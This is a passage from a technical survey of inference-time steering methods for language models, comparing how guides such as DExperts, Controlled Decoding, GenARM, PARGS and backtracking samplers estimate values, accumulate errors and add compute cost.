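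Researchers sometimes choose the plain average for numerical reasons. A scorer could learn the sequence-level weight by regressing on $\exp(\lambda r)$, but *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024) generally recommends regressing on the reward itself, because the exponentials become very large under strong steering. At $\lambda = 50$, the targets for rewards of 0 and 1 would be 1 and about $5 \times 10^{21}$. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats the CD-Q and CD-FUDGE losses as squared-error versions of the conditions that the optimal sequence-level weights satisfy, and compares them with losses on a logarithmic scale, which keep the targets manageable.

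Training an ordinary reward model on unfinished responses does not solve the problem. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that steering with such a model produces a ratio of two different RLHF policies. Under a single policy, the probability of the next token is the probability of the text with that token divided by the probability of the text without it, but here the numerator and denominator come from different policies. The paper also shows that finding a tokenwise rule equivalent to a single RLHF policy is intractable, and presents its method as a compromise.

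### Whose future the weight predicts

The worked example gives every method the same exact $q$. In practice each method estimates how a different writer would finish the text:

- **DExperts** reflects its tuning corpora, which for toxicity were online comments. For any two language models, $p^{+}/p^{-}$ is the factor by which a token changes the odds that the text came from the expert and not the anti-expert.
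- **CriticControl** reflects the base model at a temperature of 2. If the base model would choose a good ending over a bad one with probability 0.90, it does so with probability 0.75 at that temperature, and the critic learns the lower figure.
- **CD-FUDGE** reflects the base model at its ordinary settings.
- **RAD** reflects the people who wrote its labelled comments and reviews.

Such differences can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the experts in the hotel example were trained on reviews in which "lovely" was often sarcastic, so they estimated the chance of a positive review after that word at 0.5 instead of 0.9. DExperts would then give "lovely" a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.54. Switching to FUDGE with the exact values would lower the probability only from 0.54 to 0.29.

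Errors that affect all candidates equally can cancel, but the kind that cancels depends on the rule. Controlled Decoding is unaffected if the scorer adds the same amount to every value, FUDGE if the classifier multiplies every probability by the same number, and DExperts if the experts multiply all the odds by the same number. This helps explain why a guide can work on a base model it was not built for, even when its estimates of $q$ are wrong.

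### Implicit value functions

Some guides supply a value function without anyone training a scorer. Suppose a developer tunes a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the best policy $\pi^*$ for a reward $r$, with a penalty on drift of strength $\beta = 1/\lambda$. Rearranging the closed-form solution recovers the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

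$Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-probability ratio ranks responses exactly as the reward does. The ratio for a whole response is a sum over its tokens, and each term measures how much one token raises the soft value:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)} = V_{\text{soft}}(s \oplus v) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)$$

Adding the terms for an unfinished response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the gain in soft value since the prompt. Researchers call this sum an *implicit value function*. DPO trains the tuned model so that the log-ratio is higher for answers people prefer, so a public DPO model and the model it came from can serve as a guide without further training.

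Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *Weak-to-Strong Search* that the reference model in the ratio need not be the model being steered. They used a 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version to choose among passages sampled from Llama 3 70B Instruct. The two small models won only about 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, yet they raised the large model's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same signal to guide a Monte Carlo tree search.

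Proxy-tuning applies the same ratio token by token. If the base model is also the reference model and $\alpha$ is 1, the formula returns the tuned model, which is the sequence-level optimum. With a larger base model, the ratio still measures soft values for the small model's completions, so the result is an approximation.

The ratio is a value function only if tuning produced the best policy for the reward. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cautions that an arbitrary scorer conditioned on text may not be such a policy, in which case the identity may not hold. A DExperts anti-expert doesn't meet the condition either, because it is a model of bad text rather than the model the expert was tuned from.

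In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) nevertheless count DExperts and proxy-tuning as implicit value methods, and FUDGE and Controlled Decoding as explicit ones. They put both groups into one sampling rule and use the symbol $V^*$ for both values. But the two values differ, because the implicit one is a soft value, while their explicit scorer learns an average reward with the CD-FUDGE loss. In their experiments the implicit value worked better on single tokens and the explicit value on longer passages.

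*Merge and Guide* (2025) more often found the explicit value better than the log-ratio. It attributes the gap to tuned models that had not converged well, since their flaws carry over into the log-ratio and steering amplifies them. So which is better depends partly on how well the small model was tuned.

### Autoregressive reward models

An *autoregressive reward model* is a language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, define the reward of a response as a sum over its tokens:

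$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They train $\pi_r$ on pairs of responses so that the one people preferred gets the higher total. In a model trained for harmlessness, "respect" and "kind" received high token rewards, and "ignore" and "cruel" low ones. The steering rule multiplies the base probability by the reward model's:

$$\tilde p(v \mid s) \;\propto\; p(v \mid s)\,\pi_r(v \mid s)^{1/\beta}$$

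This resembles DExperts without the anti-expert. Training needs no reference model, so developers can pair one reward model with different base models. One run of the reward model also scores every token in the vocabulary.

Requiring rewards to be log-probabilities might seem restrictive, since the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. Xu and colleagues prove that it costs nothing for complete responses. Any reward $r$ can be replaced with:

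$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \log \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}$$

The two rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so they rank responses identically and have the same sequence-level optimum.

The proof does not cover the token-by-token rule. Suppose the base model begins its answer with "Yes" or "Well", each with probability 0.5. One possible response begins with "Yes" and 99 begin with "Well". All 100 are equally good, so correct steering would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. The equivalent log-probability reward assigns each response a probability of 0.01, so the reward model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01. With $\beta = 1$, the steering rule lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.01. This happens because the reward model weights all good continuations equally, however unlikely the base model is to write them.

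Real reward models start from a trained language model, so they are unlikely to behave this badly, but that starting point can also sharpen the output distribution. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues started both the base and the reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter model and set $\beta = 1$. With this setup, before any reward training, the rule squares the base probabilities, which is equivalent to halving the temperature. Some of this sharpening probably remains after training. Methods that divide by a reference model avoid it, because an untrained guide cancels out against the reference.

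In that experiment, GPT-4 judged answers to 300 prompts. GenARM won 65% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26%. Against a DPO-tuned model it won 48% and lost 45%, effectively a tie. Xu and colleagues also used a 7B reward model to steer a 70B model. This recovered more than 70% of the gap to a DPO-tuned 70B model when both were compared with a 7B model's answers. When both were compared with GPT-4's answers, GenARM recovered just over 60% of the gap with a length correction and 50% without it.

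GenARM handles several goals at once by raising each reward model's probabilities to a separate power and multiplying the results. *PARM* (2025) instead uses a single reward model that adjusts to the user's preferences, and *UniARM* (2026) continues this work. *TARo* (2026) replaces the fixed steering strength with a small trained router that decides at each token how to combine the two models' logits.

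Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, apply the method to models that answer questions about images. They create preference pairs without human labels by having the model answer from several altered copies of an image and merge these answers into one, which they treat as better than the model's original answer. They describe the signal as a log-probability ratio between the reward model and the base model, but their sampling formula multiplies by the reward model's probability alone, as GenARM's does.

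## Scoring tokens, scoring blocks, and errors in the score

A prefix scorer can choose among passages of several tokens instead of reweighting every token. The damage from the scorer's errors depends on how often the decoder uses the scorer and how strongly the scores influence its choices.

### Choosing among blocks

The blockwise version of Controlled Decoding repeats three steps:

1. Sample K blocks of M tokens from the base model, each continuing the current prefix.
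2. Score the prefix with each block added.
3. Keep the block with the highest score, discard the others and continue from there until a kept block ends the response.

This rule has no $\lambda$, so a developer steers harder by raising K or by shortening the blocks, which makes selection more frequent. If one block covers the whole response, the method becomes best-of-K ranked by the prefix scorer. If each block is one token (M = 1), it keeps the highest-scoring of K sampled tokens.

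Mudgal and colleagues extend the best-of-K bound on KL divergence to this procedure:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\left\lceil \frac{L_x}{M} \right\rceil\right]$$

$L_x$ is the length of the response to prompt $x$, so the last factor is the number of blocks. With K = 4, each block adds at most 0.64. For a 128-token response, the bound is 2.5 with blocks of 32 tokens, 5.1 with blocks of 16 and 10.2 with blocks of 8.

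Mudgal and colleagues varied the block size on the helpfulness and harmlessness task and found that smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the efficiency gain over best-of-K would disappear.

The divergence in this comparison is the upper bound, not a measured value. Beirami and colleagues showed that the bound is close to the true divergence only when the same output rarely comes up twice, so it is loosest for short blocks. Four samples of one token often include repeats, while four samples of 32 tokens almost never do. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, keeping the better of four samples causes a divergence of at most 0.22, about a third of the bound. The loose bound may therefore explain some of the apparent disadvantage of small blocks. Some of the disadvantage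 is probably real, because two candidate tokens often lead to nearly the same expected reward, while two 32-token passages can differ enough for a noisy scorer to tell them apart.

### How accurate the scores are

Mudgal and colleagues checked their scorers on 1,500 test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people had chosen the better of two responses. The full-text reward model matched people's choices on 70.9% of pairs, CD-Q on 63.1% and CD-FUDGE on 62.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between CD-Q and CD-FUDGE is about three pairs.

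These figures are low, especially since the test used complete responses, which are easier to score than the unfinished ones the scorers normally handle. Both scorers were trained on the reward model's scores, so they can reproduce its mistakes and add their own. Mudgal and colleagues think noise in the training data is the likely cause of the low figures, and they regard good accuracy on this test as necessary but not sufficient. The scorers were also trained on responses to Reddit conversations rather than Anthropic's dialogues, which may have lowered their accuracy.

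Scores can agree on pairs and still differ greatly in how noisy they are. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that CD-FUDGE did worse than CD-Q at lengthening responses block by block because its length predictions were noisier. Both methods worked well token by token.

This is plausible, because picking the highest score favours overestimates. Suppose 16 blocks are equally good and the scorer's errors are normally distributed. The winning block's score will then be too high by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, even though the block is no better than the others. Tokenwise steering at a moderate $\lambda$ is less sensitive to these errors, since a small error in a score changes the odds between two tokens only slightly.

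### Reward models trained on finished texts

ARGS needs no separate prefix scorer. It takes an ordinary reward model, multiplies its score for the unfinished text by $\beta$ and adds the result to the candidate token's log-probability. Developers train such a model on pairs of complete responses with the *Bradley-Terry loss*:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in reward into a probability. The loss does not involve prefixes, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* proves that a model can minimize it while giving prefixes arbitrary scores. The proof treats a response's reward as the sum of its tokens' rewards, and training determines only that sum. In the extreme case, the last token gets the whole reward and the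 earlier ones get none, so ARGS would not steer the base model until the last token.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network may do better, since what it learns from complete texts can carry over to unfinished ones. In the paper's test of this, two people compared pairs of Reddit summaries, some complete and some cut short, and picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's preferences matched theirs on 80% of complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. The results for the cut pairs are close to chance, but the test used only 40 examples, about ten at each length, so it cannot show much more than a tendency.

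The paper's alternative, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts both responses in a pair to the same length and labels the preferred response's prefix as the preferred one. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that people would prefer the full response that began with the first prefix over the one that began with the second. These responses come from the preference data, so PARGS, like RAD, scores a prefix by predicting how a source other than the base model would complete it.

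Training on prefixes gives them meaningful scores, but the resulting policy is still a ratio of two RLHF policies. When token $v$ extends the prefix $s$ to length $i$, the rule is:

$$\pi(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_i(s \oplus v)}{\pi_{i-1}(s)}$$

Each $\pi_i$ is the RLHF policy for texts of exactly $i$ tokens, and policies for different lengths generally give the same token different probabilities. Suppose the base model gives two opening tokens equal probability, and both score 0. Every token after the first opening also scores 0, while the second opening leads to two equally likely tokens that score +1 and −1. At $\beta = 1$, the policy for one-token texts gives each opening a probability of 0.50. The policy for two-token texts gives the second opening 0.61, because exponentiating the scores raises the weight of the +1 token more than it lowers the weight of the −1 token. PARGS would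 choose the opening with the one-token policy and the next token with the two-token policy.

The policies agree if the scores are *consistent*, meaning that $\exp(\beta r(s))$ equals the base model's average of $\exp(\beta r(s \oplus v))$ over the next token. PARGS's training does not enforce this.

The experiments compared average rewards on 100 samples per task, as measured by a separate full-text reward model:

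| Task and base model | Top-k sampling, no guide | CD-FUDGE | ARGS | PARGS, greedy | PARGS, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 0.32 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −1.08 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| Instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

ARGS always took the highest-scoring token, so the greedy version of PARGS is the fairer comparison. Greedy PARGS was clearly better than ARGS on summaries but no better on dialogue. Even with sampling, PARGS's advantage over ARGS and CD-FUDGE on dialogue was not statistically significant. Six people compared answers to instructions without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred PARGS to ARGS in 45% of cases and called 50% ties, but there were only 20 evaluations.

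ARGS did much better than unguided sampling on summaries, which would be surprising if its prefix scores were arbitrary. Although the theorem shows a gap in the training, the reward model evidently learned something useful about unfinished summaries.

CD-FUDGE ranked last among the guided methods, but in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* a scorer trained the same way beat ARGS on summaries. That experiment used different models and chose among blocks, so the ranking may depend on the decoding rule as much as on the scorer.

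Even a better scorer can be given too much weight. In a separate test on summaries with ten candidates per token, *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* reports that PARGS's average reward rose from −0.02 at $\beta = 0.5$ to 3.88 at $\beta = 2.0$, then fell to 2.65 at $\beta = 2.5$.

### How small errors build up

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a scorer is slightly wrong at every token. Its tokenwise rule multiplies each candidate's base probability by $\hat V(s \oplus v)$, an estimate of the sequence-level weight, the average exponentiated reward over the base model's completions. If the estimates are exact, the rule samples from the sequence-level optimum.

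In their first example, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the goal is a text without c. A correct sampler would choose a and b equally often. If the scorer detects every c but overrates each prefix ending in a by 10%, the rule chooses a with probability 0.524 each time. This bias hardly matters for one letter, but it accumulates because it is the same at every step. The KL divergence between the output and the correct distribution is 0.11 for a text of 100 letters and 1.13 for one of 1,000.

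More generally, if the overestimate is a fraction $\varepsilon$ and the text has $H$ letters, the *total variation distance* between the two distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event) grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, until they barely overlap. Every text still avoids c, so this error only changes the relative probabilities of acceptable texts.

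The errors accumulate because the rule rescales the probabilities after every token. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete text $y$, where $s_t$ is its first $t$ tokens:

$$\hat\pi(y) = p(y)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\hat V(s_t)}{\sum_v p(v \mid s_{t-1})\,\hat V(s_{t-1} \oplus v)}$$

If the estimates are consistent, each denominator equals $\hat V(s_{t-1})$ and cancels the numerator before it. Only the final value divided by the initial one remains, so errors in the intermediate values have no effect. In the letter example, the terms don't cancel. After an a, the scorer's estimate for the prefix is 1.10 times the true value, but its scores for the next letter average 1.05 times that value. The rule doesn't correct for this mismatch, and the factors from such mismatches multiply over the text.

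Their second example is a scorer that lags by one token. The base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. At the strength used, the optimum writes 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer gives each candidate the correct value of the prefix *before* that candidate, so all candidates get the same score and steering has no effect, even though every estimate is within a factor of two of the true value. Real scorers could easily lag like this, since a mistake in a proof or a program may become obvious only some tokens later.

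A low average error is not enough to prevent such failures. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the estimated log-values have a small average squared error over both the base model's texts and the target distribution's. Yet any algorithm that relies on those estimates without access to the true final reward produces exponentially too rarely a set of texts that holds at least a quarter of the target's probability. An early choice can lead to prefixes that the base model rarely produces, where the scorer may be badly wrong with little effect on its average error. Prefix scorers commonly train on squared error over the base model's samples, so a low training loss does not rule out this problem.

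The $H$ in this theory counts decisions, each of which can choose a block instead of a token. A 128-token response in blocks of 32 takes four decisions, which may be another advantage of long blocks. But the theory covers sampling in proportion to value, whereas blockwise Controlled Decoding always picks the highest-scoring candidate block.

### Backtracking

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, lets the decoder delete tokens. From a prefix $s$, it can move in two directions, with these weights:

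- **Add token $v$:** $p(v \mid s)\,\hat V(s \oplus v)$
- **Delete the last token:** $\hat V(s)$

VGB normalizes the weights and samples a move from them. With consistent estimates, the weights for adding a token sum to $\hat V(s)$, so the decoder deletes half the time. Deletion becomes more likely if a prefix scored higher than its continuations do. In the lagging-scorer example, VGB deletes a new 0 about 65% of the time and a new 1 about 41% of the time, so information that arrives one token late is still useful.

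If the true reward is available for finished texts, the walk eventually produces them in exactly the right proportions. Errors in the value estimates for unfinished texts only slow it down. When every estimate is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the truth, the number of moves in one run grows roughly as $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$. A run may stop at an unfinished text, and repeating runs until one ends at a finished text raises the total to about $H^3$, which a known modification reduces to $H^2$. By comparison, tokenwise steering takes $H$ steps. Without the true final reward, or with estimates that are accurate only on average, VGB guarantees only that it won't make most of the target's typical texts much rarer than they should be.

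The version in the experiments stops at the first finished text, a shortcut that Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge can bias the output. In their most informative test, a small transformer had to complete strings of balanced brackets. It had trained mostly on square brackets, and the test opening contained only round ones. Each row summarizes 3,000 completions, steered by the same trained scorer in every row but the first:

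| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guide | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Tokenwise steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8, blocks of 4 tokens | 136 | 72.6% | 104 |
| Best of 8, blocks of 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32, blocks of 1 token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |

VGB corrected most of the tokenwise method's mistakes without losing variety. Blockwise selection could match or exceed VGB's accuracy, but only by repeating the same few answers. Shorter blocks made the output more accurate and less varied, as stronger steering would. Increasing the number of one-token candidates from 8 to 32 reduced both accuracy and variety, which fits the idea that a larger pool makes selecting a candidate the scorer overrates more likely.

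Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, and it cut the number of steps by about 80%. But in a second test, on the same opening and 11 others, it matched the correct distribution no better than tokenwise steering did. Plain VGB came closer than tokenwise steering on all 12 openings.

The other results are more mixed. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than tokenwise steering, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and the number of distinct ones. VGB also produced more valid test cases, but this advantage disappeared when the scorer was given the model's internal state for only the last token instead of an average over the response. On a synthetic task that makes a trained scorer lag, VGB found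 correct answers faster than tokenwise steering, but only while the scorer was partly trained.

Backtracking can help even without a trained scorer. In one test, the same Qwen model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", and it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. The standard method blocks every token containing an "e", and one of its sentences misspelled "hamburgers" as "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

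These texts are at most 50 tokens long, and none of the tasks involves human preferences or toxicity. The results show that backtracking can correct a scorer's mistakes, but not how much tokenwise steering loses over a chat response of several hundred tokens.

### Logit arithmetic over long texts

Logit arithmetic avoids this accumulation in one special case, when the anti-expert is the base model and $\alpha = 1$. The output distribution is then the expert's own, including its flaws. The guide's value for a prefix is the expert's probability of that prefix divided by the base model's. The average of this ratio over the base model's next token equals the ratio for the current prefix, so the values are consistent and the intermediate factors cancel.

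Rohatgi and colleagues prove the general version, that tokenwise steering does not amplify errors in the value estimates if those estimates are the exact values for *some* reward, even the wrong one. They suggest this explains why Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that implicit values work better than explicit ones on single tokens.

The proof generally doesn't cover DExperts and proxy-tuning, because they steer a base model that differs from the anti-expert. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expert gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the anti-expert gives each 0.5. The expert-to-anti-expert ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average under the base model is 1.16 instead of 1. Relative to a response that passes through no such prefixes, one that passes through 20 gets about a nineteenth of the weight it would have if the same ratios reweighted whole responses. Setting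 $\alpha$ to a value other than 1 or truncating the candidate set can also break consistency.

Whether this does noticeable harm is unknown. Rohatgi and colleagues do not test logit arithmetic, and the main DExperts and proxy-tuning experiments were not designed to measure how errors grow with length. Zhang and colleagues steered reasoning over thousands of tokens, and their steered model sometimes failed to recover from a wrong assumption. Accumulated error could explain this, but the 1.5-billion-parameter guide could also have been too weak to detect the mistake.

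## What each method costs at inference

All these methods run the base model for every token they write. The extra cost depends on how often the guide runs and how large it is. Processing one token takes a model about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, so the computation for each token of output is roughly:

$$C \approx 2\,\big(b\,N_{\text{base}} + g\,N_{\text{guide}}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables, and $b$ and $g$ are the numbers of tokens the base model and the guide process for each output token.

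| Method | Base model, b | Guide, g | Guide can run alongside the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, proxy-tuning, GeDi | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Scorer with a single output, k candidates | 1 | k | No |
| Scorer with an output for every vocabulary item | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Blockwise selection from K blocks | K | K | No |

The differences in the last column affect latency. An expert and an anti-expert need only the prefix, so they can run at the same time as the base model if they are on separate GPUs. A single-output scorer can't run until the base model has proposed candidates. Mudgal and colleagues count one call to the scorer per token, but a single-output scorer's call has to cover every candidate.

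Some methods avoid training a prefix scorer by completing the response after each candidate token and scoring the result. Xu and colleagues point out that this substantially increases the computation needed at inference. With ten candidates and a 256-token response, the base model would generate an average of more than 1,200 tokens for each token it keeps.

### Calculated computation and measured time

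Deng and Raffel calculated the cost of RAD and several earlier methods in FLOPs. Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens on a single GPU. The table combines both sets of figures for GPT-2 Large. The calculated figures for the Small and Medium pairs and for the anti-expert alone follow Deng and Raffel's method but are not their own.

| Method | Calculated computation | Measured seconds | Measured time relative to base |
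|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guide | 1.0× | 0.094 | 1.0× |
| DExperts, Small pair | 1.2× | 0.186 | 2.0× |
| DExperts, Medium pair | 1.9× | 0.240 | 2.6× |
| DExperts, Large anti-expert only | 2.0× | 0.248 | 2.6× |
| GeDi, Medium guide | 1.9× | 0.276 | 2.9× |
| DExperts, Large pair | 3.0× | 0.334 | 3.6× |
| RAD, Small scorer, 20 candidates | 3.4× | – | – |
| PPLM | 4.0× | 25.39 | 270× |

Deng and Raffel estimate that DExperts takes 3.0 times as much compute as the base model alone and RAD takes 3.4 times, assuming two GPT-2 Large models for DExperts and a GPT-2 Small scorer for RAD. If DExperts also used GPT-2 Small guides, it would take only 1.2 times as much compute as the base model, because it runs a guide twice per token while RAD runs its guide 20 times. Basing the estimate on the Large pair is reasonable in one respect, since Deng and Raffel also use that pair's results when they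 compare text quality. But Liu and colleagues found that the Small pair removed slightly more toxicity, with some loss of fluency, so a developer could choose the smaller models.

The compute RAD needs also depends on the number of candidates. Deng and Raffel ran some experiments with 50 candidates, which by the same calculation would take 7.0 times as much compute as GPT-2 Large alone.

With LLaMA 65B as the base model, the calculated compute falls to 1.02 times that of the base model alone for DExperts and 1.03 times for RAD, because any GPT-2 guide is tiny next to it. The DExperts figure is hypothetical, since GPT-2 and LLaMA do not share a vocabulary. RAD can run despite this mismatch, but it would need more compute with a scorer from the LLaMA family. The smallest LLaMA model Deng and Raffel list has 7 billion parameters, and using that size for every guide would raise the compute to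 1.2 times for DExperts and 3.0 times for RAD with 20 candidates. Steering a large model therefore adds very little compute only when a very small guide works with it.

Proxy-tuning had no such guide for Llama 2. Its two 7B models add about 20% to the computation of a 70B base model but more than double the computation of a 13B base model.

The measured times are all higher than expected from the calculated computation. The Small pair adds only 24% to the computation but doubles the time. This is probably because a GPU runs a model's layers in order, and a small layer can take nearly as long as a large one when there is too little work to fill the GPU. The Small pair has 24 layers in total and the base model has 36, so counting layers predicts the pair's running time better than counting FLOPs does.

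PPLM shows the largest gap between the calculated and measured figures. Deng and Raffel assume one gradient update per token, whereas Liu and colleagues used ten. Ten updates would raise the calculated figure to about 31 times the base model's, which still leaves most of the measured factor of 270 unexplained.

### Caching the scorer's work

A single-output scorer would be much slower if it reread the whole text for every candidate. At step $t$ it would process about $t$ tokens for each of $k$ candidates, so for a response of $m$ tokens the total is:

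$$k\,(1 + 2 + \cdots + m) = \frac{k\,m(m+1)}{2}$$

If a scorer reprocesses the whole prefix for every candidate token, the number of tokens it processes grows as $km^2$, where $k$ is the number of candidates per step and $m$ is the response length. RAD reduces this to $km$ by using a one-directional scorer, in which each token's internal representation depends only on the tokens before it. Adding a token leaves the earlier representations unchanged, so the scorer can store them and process only the new candidate. For 20 candidates and a 500-token response, it processes 10,000 tokens instead of about 2.5 million. A bidirectional classifier such as BERT can't reuse stored representations this way, because each new token changes the representations of all the earlier ones.

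Even with caching, the compute per token grows with context length, because each new token must attend to everything in the cache. In Deng and Raffel's formula, this extra work is $n/(12d)$ of the rest, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the context and $d$ is the model's width. For GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, it is about 0.5% at 50 tokens, so they could safely ignore it in their short experiments. It reaches 11% at the model's limit of 1,024 tokens.

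### Scoring every token in one pass

A scorer can avoid the factor of $k$ by scoring every vocabulary item at once, as a language model does. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, identifies querying each candidate separately as the main inefficiency of token-level guidance and describes two methods that avoid it.

*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) contrasts a scorer like RAD's, which needs $k$ passes, with one that reads the prefix once and scores all possible next tokens through its output layer. The paper uses a low-rank approximation of the reward model, which restricts the form of the scores so that one query can produce all of them.

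The other method is FaRMA, from *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025). It has the same architecture as a left-to-right language model but is trained with a different loss, designed to favour prefixes that can lead to the best responses. The compute it needs at inference does not depend on the number of candidates.

If a scorer the size of GPT-2 Small has an output for each of about 50,000 vocabulary items, the larger output layer adds about 45% to the computation of each pass. One such pass still takes about a fourteenth of the computation needed to score 20 candidates separately. Training such a scorer is the harder problem, as Han and colleagues found with their action-value critic.

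### An estimate for CriticControl

Kim and colleagues give no decoding times in the CriticControl preprint. They reweight ten candidates per token and describe the critic as a steering layer on the frozen model, but do not state its size. The estimates below are for GPT-2 Large, their base model for detoxification, under different assumptions about the critic:

| Assumed critic | Estimated computation |
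|---|---|
| Separate model the size of GPT-2 Small | 2.2× |
| Small layer on the base model's internal states | 10× |
| Separate model the size of GPT-2 Large | 11× |

The middle row best fits the description of CriticControl. A small layer takes little compute, but to value a candidate it needs the base model's internal state after that candidate, so the base model has to process all ten. One of the ten becomes the next token, and its logits are then ready for the next step, so the estimate is 10 rather than 11. The value of the current prefix, which is the denominator in CriticControl's rule, is also available from the previous step.

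The time would probably grow much less than the computation if the model processed the ten candidates together. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) measured this effect with a 2-billion-parameter model on a laptop. Each pass has to read all 1.1 GB of the model's weights from memory, and the arithmetic for a few extra tokens adds little time. A pass over 8 tokens took 1.58 times as long as a pass over one, and a pass over 16 took 2.04 times as long.

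If GPT-2 Large behaved similarly, scoring ten candidates at once would take about 1.7 times as long as ordinary generation. This estimate is rough because the laptop test processed consecutive tokens, while CriticControl compares alternatives for the same position. A busy server would also gain less from scoring candidates together, because it already processes many users' requests at once and has less spare capacity for the extra arithmetic. In that case, the estimated computation is a better guide to running time.

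### Memory and streaming

DExperts has to keep three models in memory. When the base model is GPT-2 Large, a GPT-2 Small expert and anti-expert add about a third to the parameter count, while a Large pair triples it. Each model also stores its own cache of the prefix.

RAD needs only one extra model, but Deng and Raffel acknowledge that its memory use grows with the number of candidates. Copying the cached prefix for each candidate also slows generation. With GPT-2 Small as the scorer at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about 37 MB per 1,000 tokens. Twenty copies of a 1,000-token prefix therefore take about 740 MB, around three times as much as the scorer's weights. In principle the candidates could share one copy, since only the entries for the last token differ.

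Tokenwise methods can show each token to the user as soon as they choose it. Best-of-K has to finish and score all K responses before it shows anything. Blockwise selection has about the same throughput as best-of-K for the same K, but Mudgal and colleagues point out that the user waits for only one block before seeing text. With 32-token blocks and a 500-token response, the first text can appear after 32 tokens instead of 500. VGB, the backtracking method, fits streaming poorly because it may delete text that the user has already read.

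### Steering only where the base model is uncertain

A method can also save computation by not intervening on most tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* calls the scorer only when the *entropy* of the base model's next-token distribution is above a threshold. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many are plausible. The base model already produces the logits needed to compute entropy, so the check adds almost no computation.

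The best threshold was close to 1.0 for most models and tasks. The share of tokens above it varied, and harmful requests needed more steering than ordinary ones. Rewards usually peaked when the method steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more sometimes reduced them. Steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. Steering only the first tokens of a response was competitive on safety when the budget was small, but did worse on helpfulness. When GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 10, sparse and full steering differed by about half a point at most.

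With ten candidates and a scorer as large as the base model, the paper estimates that steering every token takes about ten times the compute of a forward pass. Steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 in most settings and, by the paper's count, used a quarter of the compute (2 versus 8).

This count leaves out some of the work for both methods. The sparse method also needs the base model's own pass, and the scorer must still process the tokens it did not steer, which brings the total to about 3.8 passes per token. Best-of-8 must score its eight responses as well as generate them, which brings its total to 16. The sparse method still uses only about a quarter as many passes.

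A smaller scorer reduces the computation further. The paper also used a 4-billion-parameter scorer to guide a 14-billion-parameter model. Guiding 20% of tokens this way would take about 1.8 times the computation of the base model alone.

The paper also measured running times on an NVIDIA H200 GPU for 100 prompts. It compared ordinary best-of-N with a combination of best-of-N and sparse steering that reached the same quality from fewer samples:

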